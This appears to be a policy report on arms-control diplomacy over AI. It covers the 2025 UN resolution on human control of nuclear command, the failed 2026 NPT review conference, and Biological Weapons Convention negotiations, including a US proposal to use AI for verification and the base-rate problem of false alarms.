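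The three governments had pledged to keep people involved in critical actions, and they alone decided what that meant. The resolution would have extended the pledge to all of NC3, asked them to report on how they were keeping it, and brought the subject back before the Assembly a year later. All three voted against the paragraph that brought it back. These differences and the vote suggest they objected partly to other countries supervising the pledge, although they did not describe their objection that way.

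The United States also disliked repeating the same contentious votes every year. Its delegate asked sponsors to present their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead. The request applied to the whole group of nuclear resolutions, most of them much older than this one.

The joint statement was useful because in it the Trump administration publicly repeated a promise made under Joe Biden, including the word "informing", which Congress had left out of its own version. Donald Trump had returned to office nine months earlier, and his administration had dropped or opposed much of the previous government's work on AI. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, wrote that the votes of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger". That view is too pessimistic about the United States, Britain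 and France, which rejected the resolution but confirmed the commitment. It is more reasonable for Russia and North Korea, which have made no such commitment.

Russia explained its vote in more detail than the three Western states. Its delegate argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of the wider strategic balance, and mainly among nuclear-armed states. He also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Any commitment, he said, would therefore be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

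Russia is right that the terms are vague. SIPRI found the same, and the Lima statement has the same problem. But paragraph 3 called for talks to reach "common understandings", which would address the problem Russia described. Four other nuclear-weapon states had also made a promise without first agreeing on definitions. Russia's objection about who should take part fits its vote better, because a government that wants to discuss nuclear command only with other nuclear powers would oppose even a well-drafted General Assembly resolution.

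The remaining nuclear-armed states said less. Israel explained its votes on three other nuclear texts but did not mention this one in that speech. North Korea defended its right to nuclear weapons in its speech. The day before the vote, India and Pakistan discussed a series of resolutions but gave no reason for abstaining on this one.

China's abstention is more revealing, because the Assembly had quoted China's own promise with approval. The resolution went further than the Lima statement, as did the Seoul Blueprint, which China had also declined to join. Both decisions are consistent with China accepting the narrow promise and wanting to avoid the wider one, though it may have had other reasons each time.

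### The sponsors' reply

UN rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own text, so Mexico could not answer the objections after the vote. The closest it came to a reply was its speech introducing the draft on 30 October. The Mexican delegate said that consultations had begun in July, that the draft reflected proposals from other delegations, and that it would cost the UN nothing and create no new body or process. The delegate said its measures were meant for the period before complete nuclear disarmament and warned that failing to start on the problem could lead to catastrophe.

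Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate said afterwards that he regretted how much less ambitious Mexico had made the draft to win over other states, when the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. He also objected to the word "possible" in the title, because he considered the risks real, and wanted the discussion to cover AI throughout the life of a nuclear weapon.

Egypt's complaint points to a mistake in the sponsors' bargaining, at least in hindsight, because they weakened the text without gaining any votes from nuclear-armed states. The changes did help with other states. Switzerland said the improved focus and balance had contributed to its yes vote, and Japan abstained but praised the revisions and offered to continue talking. Australia encouraged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon states, since they have to manage the risk.

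The large majority does not give the resolution much legal weight. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of Assembly resolutions that declared their use illegal. It held that the resolutions showed deep concern but, because so many states had voted against them or abstained, did not establish that states accepted a legal ban. The same reasoning would apply to resolution 80/23. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a "cautious move toward risk reduction" limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The resolution's main value is political, because a government that automates part of its nuclear command will now have to explain itself to a majority that has formally asked it not to give up human control.

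### The resolution on military AI

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it, as they had its 2024 predecessor. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Bjertén and Varella report 163 votes in favour in the earlier committee vote, while Klare reports 166.

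The United States had supported the 2024 text. This time, Bjertén and Varella report, its delegation said that letting the UN decide how AI develops would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". That is strong language for what the resolution set up, a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in 2026 with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments were to discuss a report by the UN Secretary-General, including the opportunities and risks of military AI and the rules states have proposed.

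Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed this resolution nor abstained on it, so they do not seem to mind the UN discussing military AI. They resisted only the discussion of nuclear command, which would have concerned their most secret systems. The United States opposed both texts, which makes it harder to tell how much of its opposition to Mexico's resolution was about nuclear weapons and how much was about the UN.

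### Human control at the 2026 NPT review conference

Mexico's resolution had named meetings of treaty parties as places to take the matter further. The most important of these, the NPT review conference, opened in New York five months later and ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. A sentence on human control in its final document would have been the first text on the subject to have the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia. It would not have covered the other four nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

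The conference's drafts included language on human control. Russia was reportedly the only state to object, and the drafters removed the language before the conference failed over other disputes. There is no roll call to confirm that Russia objected alone, because delegations at these conferences do not vote on individual sentences and do much of their bargaining in private.

The report that Russia objected fits what the governments had said at the UN in October. The United States, Britain and France had just repeated their pledge, and had proposed similar wording for the previous review conference in 2022. China had accepted the principle in Lima. Russia had argued that any commitment would be premature. But other states may also have had objections, which they did not need to raise once Russia had objected. China might have disliked a sentence that went beyond the decision to use nuclear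 weapons, and the United States might have been wary of new international language on AI.

### How one state can remove a sentence

The conference's rules allow votes on matters of substance, but the parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president must postpone the vote for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. The parties have never adopted a final document by vote. Even in 1995, when the treaty allowed a simple majority to extend it indefinitely and a majority was ready to do so, they made the decision without a vote.

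They have good reasons for this restraint. A final document is a political commitment, so an outvoted state would feel free to ignore it. If Russia voted against a promise on nuclear command, that promise would bind it no more than the Assembly's resolution does. Every government also knows that it could be in the minority next time, and the nuclear-weapon states would be outvoted on disarmament at almost every conference.

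A text is adopted by consensus if no state formally objects to it, even if some states dislike it. Delegates negotiate the document as a package, so no part is final until the whole is agreed. Near the end, the president presents the draft that seems most likely to be adopted and asks whether any state objects. A single objection then blocks the whole document, including the parts everyone agrees on.

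This gives an objector much more power over a sentence than its supporters have. Suppose 180 governments want a sentence on human control and one refuses to accept it. If the president keeps the sentence, the one government can block the document. If the president deletes it, the 180 can save it only by threatening to block the document themselves, and few would, because most care more about other passages, such as those on disarmament or access to civilian nuclear technology. The president therefore has a strong incentive to delete the sentence, even if the objector might have been bluffing.

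Repeated deletions can also make agreement harder. Governments accept passages they dislike in return for passages they want, so a shorter draft gives them less to trade. The 2026 conference could not agree on even a heavily cut draft. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, after those of 2015 and 2022.

Deleting the human-control language did not save the conference, and it left supporters without a clear record. If the language had stayed in the last draft, they could at least have pointed to a text that failed for other reasons and that Russia might not have publicly opposed. Supporters can still issue their own joint statement, but Russia would have no reason to join it.

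The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for the countries that join it. At the end of a conference at the UN on 4 December 2026, its 75 parties called for nuclear weapons to remain under human control because of the risks of AI, as reported in Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend, and none of the governments that made the call has nuclear weapons.

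## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification

About 190 states are legally bound by the BWC's ban on biological weapons, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Governments that want to keep AI away from biological weapons already have a promise to rely on, but they have no agreed way to find out whether anyone is breaking it.

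### What the convention bans

Article I forbids parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include medicine and protection against disease. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article lists no organisms and instead defines the ban by purpose, an approach specialists call the general-purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, explains it in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) as a ban on everything relevant "unless held for a permitted purpose" and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

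A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria, but no peaceful purpose would justify a tonne of dried spores. Quantities can also reveal a weapons programme. In 1995 UN inspectors calculated that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, many times what its hospitals could have used, and Iraq then admitted that it had run a weapons programme. The inspectors relied on powers that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and would have had no such powers under the BWC.

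The ban already covers weapons made with AI because it depends on purpose. A virus designed with a biological design tool for use in an attack is as illegal as an existing virus kept for the same purpose, even if nothing like it exists in nature. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that this definition is "future-proof" and that governments should work on applying it rather than rewriting it. But it acknowledges that malicious intent is hard to prove, and proposes looking at indicators such as technical risk, oversight by senior officials, negligence and transparency.

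An AI model is not a biological agent, and it usually has many peaceful uses. A government that trained a model specifically to design biological weapons would probably break the convention's ban on developing them, although no case has tested this. A company that publishes a model that someone else misuses has not broken the convention, because only states are parties to it.

The convention applies to companies through Article IV, which requires each party to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory. Governments usually do this with criminal laws and controls on dangerous pathogens. They could disagree about whether prevention now requires rules for AI developers or whether criminal law is enough, and all still claim to comply. The convention does not require developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, check who uses design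 tools, keep model weights private or report misuse. Security Council resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged all UN members to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, does not mention AI either.

### The Soviet programme

The worst known violation began almost as soon as the convention existed. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments, with the United States and Britain, that keep its official texts. But in the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and secretly developed weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

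In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Article V obliges parties to consult one another about problems, but not to admit inspectors. Western scientists disagreed for years about whether the meat story was true. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

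By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of the organisation's sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, and their hosts told them the work was defensive. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military sites. The US government still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

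This history supports both sides of the later argument about inspections. The Soviet programme was so large that regular inspectors would have had many chances to notice something wrong. But the experts who visited in 1991 heard an innocent explanation for nearly everything they saw.

### Twenty-one measures and a failed protocol

In 1991 the BWC's parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to assess possible verification measures from a scientific and technical point of view. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting declarations, tracking transfers of equipment and using satellites. Others required access to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or install permanent monitors. For each measure the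 experts considered how much information it would produce, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

They concluded that no single measure could establish compliance but that combinations of measures would be useful. A factory's declaration that it makes vaccines proves little by itself, but an inspector who checks it against the factory's purchases of growth medium, its production records and a sample from a fermenter may find a discrepancy.

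Based on that report, a special conference in 1994 set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The talks lasted from 1995 to 2001 and produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, accept short visits to check the declarations, and admit investigators if another party accused them of a breach. A new international organisation would have run the system.

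On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and added that no amount of redrafting would make it acceptable. It had three main objections:

- The protocol would not make anyone more confident that states were complying, and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons.
- Visits would put at risk both the secrets of American biodefence and those of the country's pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies.
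- Other states could use the protocol to undermine controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

Supporters of the protocol answered that it was never meant to catch every violation. A state that cheated would have had to declare a facility and risk a visit, or hide it and risk being caught lying. They pointed out that hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting access, and that American chemical plants already received inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some also complained that the visits were weak partly because American negotiators had wanted them that way.

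The supporters had the stronger argument about secrets, but the American doubts about detection were at least half right. Visits to declared sites are a reasonable defence against a programme on the Soviet scale, which needed factories. They would do much less against a small laboratory or a single person. A few weeks after the rejection, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people in the United States, and the FBI later blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Visits under the protocol probably would not have stopped that attack.

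The American programme also showed how hard it is to judge purpose from outside. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the government had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. It also reported a plan to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax for testing a vaccine. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal. If another country had done the same work in secret, the United States would almost certainly have demanded an explanation.

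In December 2001 the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The group has not met since, but its mandate formally remains in force. Every later text on verification has had to state that the new work does not replace that mandate.

### Annual declarations and an office of four

Without a verification protocol, parties depend mainly on annual reports to one another, which they agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes, but not AI models or biological design tools.

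Submitting the reports is a political commitment that many states do not meet. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half the parties reported in a typical year. The share reached about half in 2021 and has risen a little since. Some governments lack the staff to fill in the forms, so a missing report is poor evidence of a weapons programme. A complete report is also weak evidence that a state has no programme, because nobody has the right to check it.

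The convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, began in 2006 with three full-time staff. In 2022 the parties added a fourth post, but only until 2027. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) proposed making the fourth post permanent and adding three more. It also proposed training governments that struggle with their annual reports, letting them report in stages, and reviewing the forms every five years. A review could add questions about AI, though the draft does not appear to propose any.

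### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that Ukrainian laboratories were developing biological weapons with American help. The United States had openly funded work at Ukrainian laboratories since 2005, under a programme to secure pathogens and detect outbreaks. Ukraine and the United States denied the accusation, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any such weapons programme.

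Russia then used the convention's procedures in order, first invoking Article V to obtain a formal consultative meeting of the parties, held in Geneva in August and September 2022. The parties had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Russia presented its documents, Ukraine and the United States responded to them, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion.

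In October Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed for lack of votes, and any of the three opponents could have vetoed it anyway.

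Most governments found Russia's accusation against Ukraine unconvincing, and some called it disinformation, but the convention could not settle the matter. It has no neutral inspectorate that Ukraine could have invited in and whose report might have cleared it. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia's complaint was about development. An accusation that someone is designing weapons with AI would face the same problem, with even less physical evidence.

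The dispute continued at the convention's review conference that December. Allegations about weapons research prevented the parties from agreeing on their usual article-by-article review, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The parties did agree on further work.

### The Working Group and its three packages

The 2022 conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including, for the first time since 2001, compliance and verification. The conference wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025, 50 years after the convention entered into force, but the group missed that date.

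The early talks went better than the history suggested. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, describes three days of constructive discussion of verification in December 2023. Revill, who works on weapons of mass destruction at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that governments now have tools that the protocol's negotiators lacked, such as analysis of public data and forensic techniques that trace a microbe's origin. Revill also sees a gap between what is technically possible and member states' views.

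Most of the Working Group's draft report consists of modest improvements, but three packages in it would change how the convention works.

| Package | What the October 2025 draft proposed | Main disputes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | A review group with one expert from each interested state, a reporting committee of 25, and temporary groups of up to 15 on narrow topics | Who can create temporary groups, how the committee gets its members, and whether experts must reach consensus |
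| Cooperation | A programme of training, equipment and exchanges, with a voluntary fund and a steering group of 20 states | Who may donate, what influence donors get, and restrictions on exports |
| Verification | A second working group to develop measures and report to the review conference after next | Whether measures must be legally binding, and which articles they would cover |

The cooperation package exists because of Article X, which promises parties "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries regard this exchange as what they are owed in return for their own commitments. They object when exporting countries refuse to sell them equipment or impose sanctions, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could help somebody make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing.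 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most contested issues in the talks. AI could easily become part of this dispute. A country whose scientists could not use a foreign company's biological design tool might argue that Article X entitles them to it, and the company's government might reply that access would be dangerous.

Negotiators have tied the cooperation and science packages together, even matching the order of their paragraphs, so that neither side gets what it wants first. This makes agreement possible, but it also means a dispute about sanctions can hold up a committee of scientists.

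### Who held up the talks

The Working Group decides by consensus, as NPT conferences do in practice. According to an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, a single state undid a year's progress on the last evening of the December 2024 session, but this account is second-hand. The record for 2026 is much better because Guthrie published daily reports. After the February session, Guthrie wrote that "just a few delegations" were holding up progress and that the vast majority of delegates supported the overall package.

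CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC and other subjects. Russia wanted to keep peaceful cooperation strictly separate from help for the victims of an attack. It also wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad. In February Russia called the discussion a "first reading", which obviously annoyed the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, because the talks were almost three years old.

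Russia has not rejected the packages outright. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a catalogue of documents, lists papers that Russia submitted in August 2025 on the principles of both the science mechanism and the cooperation mechanism. The papers could be a sincere contribution or an attempt to delay the mechanisms by designing rival versions.

The United States also raised objections, sometimes alone. In August it wanted only the convention's parties to be allowed to donate to the cooperation fund, although every other speaker wanted a wider pool of donors and the Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the European Union could not. The United States was also the only delegation that did not accept compromise wording on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. It wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary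 code of conduct for biologists named after a Chinese city. China replied that it had already softened its proposed wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge".

Some governments argue that only legally binding verification measures can work. Others accept a binding core but want to add voluntary measures. In August the United States questioned the wording on "legally-binding" measures. In February it had proposed that the future group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Some opponents wanted to verify Article X as well, which would mean checking whether rich countries were sharing their technology. Others pointed out that other articles contain prohibitions too. Of these, the most relevant to AI is Article III, which forbids parties to help any state acquire biological weapons. If verification left out Article III, inspectors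 could examine a state that had built a weapon but not a state that had supplied the builder with a specially trained model.

Progress was slow partly because of staffing. Several delegations consist of one person, who cannot attend parallel meetings. Diplomats also change posts every few years, and by February only a handful of those present had attended the briefings on scientific advice that experts organised before 2022. Guthrie thinks this noticeably hurt the discussion of how the science bodies should report.

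### The August 2026 session

When delegates met on 17 August, they had ten working days left, five that week and five in December. Their draft marked text they had formally agreed in green and text they had agreed in informal consultations in yellow. Meyer expected quick formal agreement on the yellow text, but in the formal session delegates objected to paragraphs they had accepted in private, starting with the first. Meyer sent them home early and told them to think about whether "they want to be serious".

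The talks went better once small groups took over the disputed subjects. These groups settled how often the scientists would report, how vacancies on their committee would be filled and how parties would review the annual declarations. The Netherlands found wording, based on Article I, that resolved almost all the remaining points about what the verification group should discuss. By the end of the session, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, up from about 60 per cent at the start of the February session.

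That number makes the talks look closer to success than they were. Even green text is provisional and lapses if the parties do not adopt the whole report. To let work continue on the rest, Meyer had also set aside the hardest questions: the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the parties' annual meeting, and economic sanctions. A country that cares about one of these has a strong reason to withhold agreement until the last day.

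### What the draft would do about AI

Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. The recommendations in the October 2025 draft refer to "emerging and converging technologies", which include AI, but do not mention AI by name. Delegates have revised the draft many times since, mostly to settle the disputes described above.

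The draft would encourage states to take voluntary steps: watch these technologies, tell one another about their national policies, promote codes of conduct for scientists and try to spot dangerous developments early. A slightly firmer sentence is based on the assumption that states will develop "necessary measures" in national law against the deliberate misuse of biology, taking their own circumstances into account. This restates Article IV without adding a specific duty. The draft makes no recommendations to AI companies, and it does not call on governments to test models or set conditions for their release.

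The science mechanism's experts would advise on developments that pose a significant risk or could help the convention, and on how countries govern them. A temporary group on AI could bring in outside specialists, including AI company employees, as long as they were citizens of states that belong to the convention. The group might give governments a shared account of what current models can do, which they now lack.

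However, its rules would make it slow. Review conferences, which meet every five years, would choose the broad themes by consensus. Under the October 2025 draft, a temporary group could start work only if no state objected within a set period, so a single government could block a study of AI. The experts would also report by consensus, although they could include minority views. In February delegates agreed on 60 days' notice for a temporary group's first meeting, unless its members accepted less. AI developers release new models much faster than the body could study them, so its advice would be most useful on questions that change slowly, such as which safeguards governments should expect of developers.

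AI also complicates verification. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that AI and new biotechnology have made the traditional methods of listing dangerous pathogens and inspecting facilities "increasingly inadequate". A newly designed agent would not appear on any list, and designing it on a computer leaves no fermenters for inspectors to find. Inspections would still have some value because making the agent requires a laboratory. The draft would have the verification group study how new technology affects its options. In September 2025, President Donald Trump proposed using AI itself to verify the ban.

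So far, governments have discussed AI mainly at side events to the talks. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a lunchtime event in August at which the United States and Germany presented AI tools for implementing the convention, and a 45-minute morning briefing, held outside the negotiations, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Simon Institute, which organised the briefing, said that frontier AI was starting to lower the planning and practical know-how barriers to misuse.

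### The December session and the 2027 conference

The Working Group's last session opened in Geneva on Monday 7 December 2026 and was due to end that Friday. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess science and technology, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). These gaps match the three packages. Guterres warned that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He asked delegates to agree on their report that week so that the next review conference could put it into effect "without delay".

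If states agreed, only two of the three gaps could close soon. The review conference, due in 2027, could create the science and cooperation mechanisms itself. It could only start another working group on verification, which under the draft would report to the next conference, in 2032. Governments would then have to negotiate and ratify any binding measures. An inspection system is unlikely before the mid-2030s, even if nobody obstructs it.

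The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 14–16 December, was to set the dates of the 2027 conference. That conference will have to approve the mechanisms and settle their membership and budgets, the size of the support unit and the first themes for the scientists. Governments could choose AI as one of those themes. The chair of the science mechanism is supposed to help select its committee before the conference, but the mechanism will not exist until the conference creates it. Meyer wanted the Working Group to find ways to put its decisions into effect in 2027, so that states would not spend another five years on preparations.

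In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, lists three needs for 2027: an institution, a verification regime and a capacity to review science. Guterres's list had cooperation instead of an institution. An institution is a more distant prospect than a cooperation mechanism. Under the October 2025 draft, states would only keep exploring "the possible establishment" of an institution, whereas many developing countries expect a cooperation mechanism in return for accepting the rest.

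If the talks fail in December, the 2027 conference will have little to adopt. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that states would pay for four more years of talks, and reports that a few delegates have begun to wonder whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons in war and could support investigations after an attack. It does not ban developing or possessing them, the stage at which AI would help most.

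## The 2025 American proposal to verify the biological weapons ban with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI ...". The United States had opposed or avoided verification of the convention for the previous 24 years. Trump said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role" and added, apparently about AI in general, "Let's see how good it is".

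The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal. He seems to have read it from a prepared text, so officials had probably approved it, but neither the White House nor the State Department published anything to explain it. He introduced the proposal by blaming the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". According to an unconfirmed rumour in Geneva, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asked for the passage late in the drafting, which would explain both the emphasis on risky research and the lack of a published explanation.

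### What the United States did next

More than two months later, the United States had still not published a written proposal. On 4 December, Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, noted the "lack of further action" and urged diplomats to hold Washington to its offer at that month's Working Group session. The American mission briefed several governments a few days before the session. One person who attended told The Trench that the plan could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked a concrete vision. The United States did not submit a working paper on the plan.

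On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at a lunchtime side event. On the official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the first question for discussion was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno suggested that AI could:

- improve the annual declarations and help governments fill them in
- flag potentially problematic research
- monitor supply chains
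- detect and investigate outbreaks
- improve the screening of DNA orders

He returned to verification in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI. Officials from three other departments then described uses such as drug development. When a campaigner asked how anyone would prepare an AI system for verification and check that it worked, they avoided the questions. The Trench's long account mentions no budget or timetable.

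Most of DiNanno's list would help governments that want to keep their promises rather than catch those that don't, which is the main purpose of verification. The plan had therefore already narrowed by the time it was first explained.

In 2026 American diplomats argued about verification without bringing up the president's system, at least in public. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August sessions do not mention the AI plan, although delegates did much of August's bargaining in private. The United States did present AI tools for implementing the convention at the August side event it held with Germany. On 24 September 2026, a year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially where they concern biological weapons.

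### How other governments responded

Within two days, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant", and Reuters quoted him as saying that it would be good to "formalise it" internationally. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* described an opening for diplomacy, given Russia's earlier accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. But the remarks Reuters quoted concerned a "general renunciation of biological weapons", which Russia had already accepted by joining the BWC. They did not commit Russia to an AI system or to inspections, and the American plan had no details. On the day of DiNanno's event, Russian objections about the role of observers reduced the annual meeting of the BWC's parties from three days to one.

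In a policy paper on arms control dated 27 November, China called for a negotiated, legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism", as quoted in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The United States rejected a similar protocol in 2001.

The Trench wrote that, apart from a few commentaries, "the world remained silent" until December. European governments have long favoured binding verification in principle, and Germany was willing to share a platform with the United States on AI tools. For decades, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has wanted a binding agreement that covers the whole convention, including its promise of cooperation. India, a member, proposed in August 2026 that any verification arrangement apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all parties. A system that one country designs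 and runs would have trouble meeting that condition, although India was not replying to Trump.

### What the software would read

By 9 December 2025, 117 of the BWC's 189 parties had submitted their declarations for the year, a record for the sixth year running. The convention's secretariat holds the declarations, and many governments let only other parties read theirs. A language model could compare them with papers, patents, job advertisements and purchasing notices in dozens of languages. It could flag, for example, a military institute that had published work on anthrax but did not appear in its country's declaration.

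Gaps in the scientific literature can also point to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Software could look for similar gaps across thousands of authors, although most scientists who stop publishing have retired or changed jobs. A good trial would give the software the declarations the Soviet Union submitted from 1987, while Biopreparat was still developing weapons, along with scientific papers of the time. If the software could not pick out Biopreparat, it would be unlikely to find a smaller programme today.

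Companies sell detailed satellite images to anyone, but a biological laboratory looks much like other buildings. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* published pictures of about ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military site that had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Some had features typical of laboratories for very dangerous pathogens. Russia says its work is defensive, and satellite images can't show whether that is true. Software could have found the construction sooner, but people were able to find it without that help.

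Trade records are better evidence of what happens inside a facility. Iraq's imports of growth medium exposed its biological weapons program in 1995, without the use of AI. Customs services and manufacturers hold the records and treat much of the detail as confidential. Customs codes also tend to group fermenters with other industrial machinery, so an analyst would often need the invoice to identify them. Banks and customs services already use machine learning to look for smuggling and sanctions evasion, which is probably the closest thing so far to a trial of the proposed use of AI.

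**Attributing outbreaks.** The task here is to find out whether an outbreak was natural and, if not, who caused it. Researchers tested one part of this in a public contest in 2020, in which teams trained software on DNA sequences that more than 1,300 laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a non-profit repository. The software then had to identify which laboratory had designed a sequence that was not in its training data. The best entry named the correct laboratory about 80% of the time and included it in its top ten guesses about 95% of the time.

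Those laboratories had all deposited their work openly, whereas a secret programme would not be in the database. It could also copy another laboratory's style to frame that laboratory. A natural strain has no designer to identify. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI used genetics to link the spores to a flask at an American army laboratory, but in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

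A more basic difficulty is that AI cannot analyse records that a government withholds. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of COVID-19, the pandemic that Trump cited, said that China had still not shared requested records, including genetic sequences from early patients.

### Five hundred false alarms

Even with good data, a detector has to search for something very rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which are breaking the ban, and a detector flags 95% of violators and 5% of innocent laboratories. On average, it will flag 4.75 violators (0.95 × 5) and about 500 innocent laboratories (0.05 × 9,995). Only about 1% of the roughly 505 alarms will be real.

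There are 1,999 innocent laboratories for every guilty one, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces far more false alarms than true ones. This surprises many people, because a detector that catches 95% of breaches sounds as if its alarms should be right 95% of the time.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
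| Catches every breach | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 5% | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| As above, followed by visits to every flagged laboratory | 3.8 | 10 | 28% |

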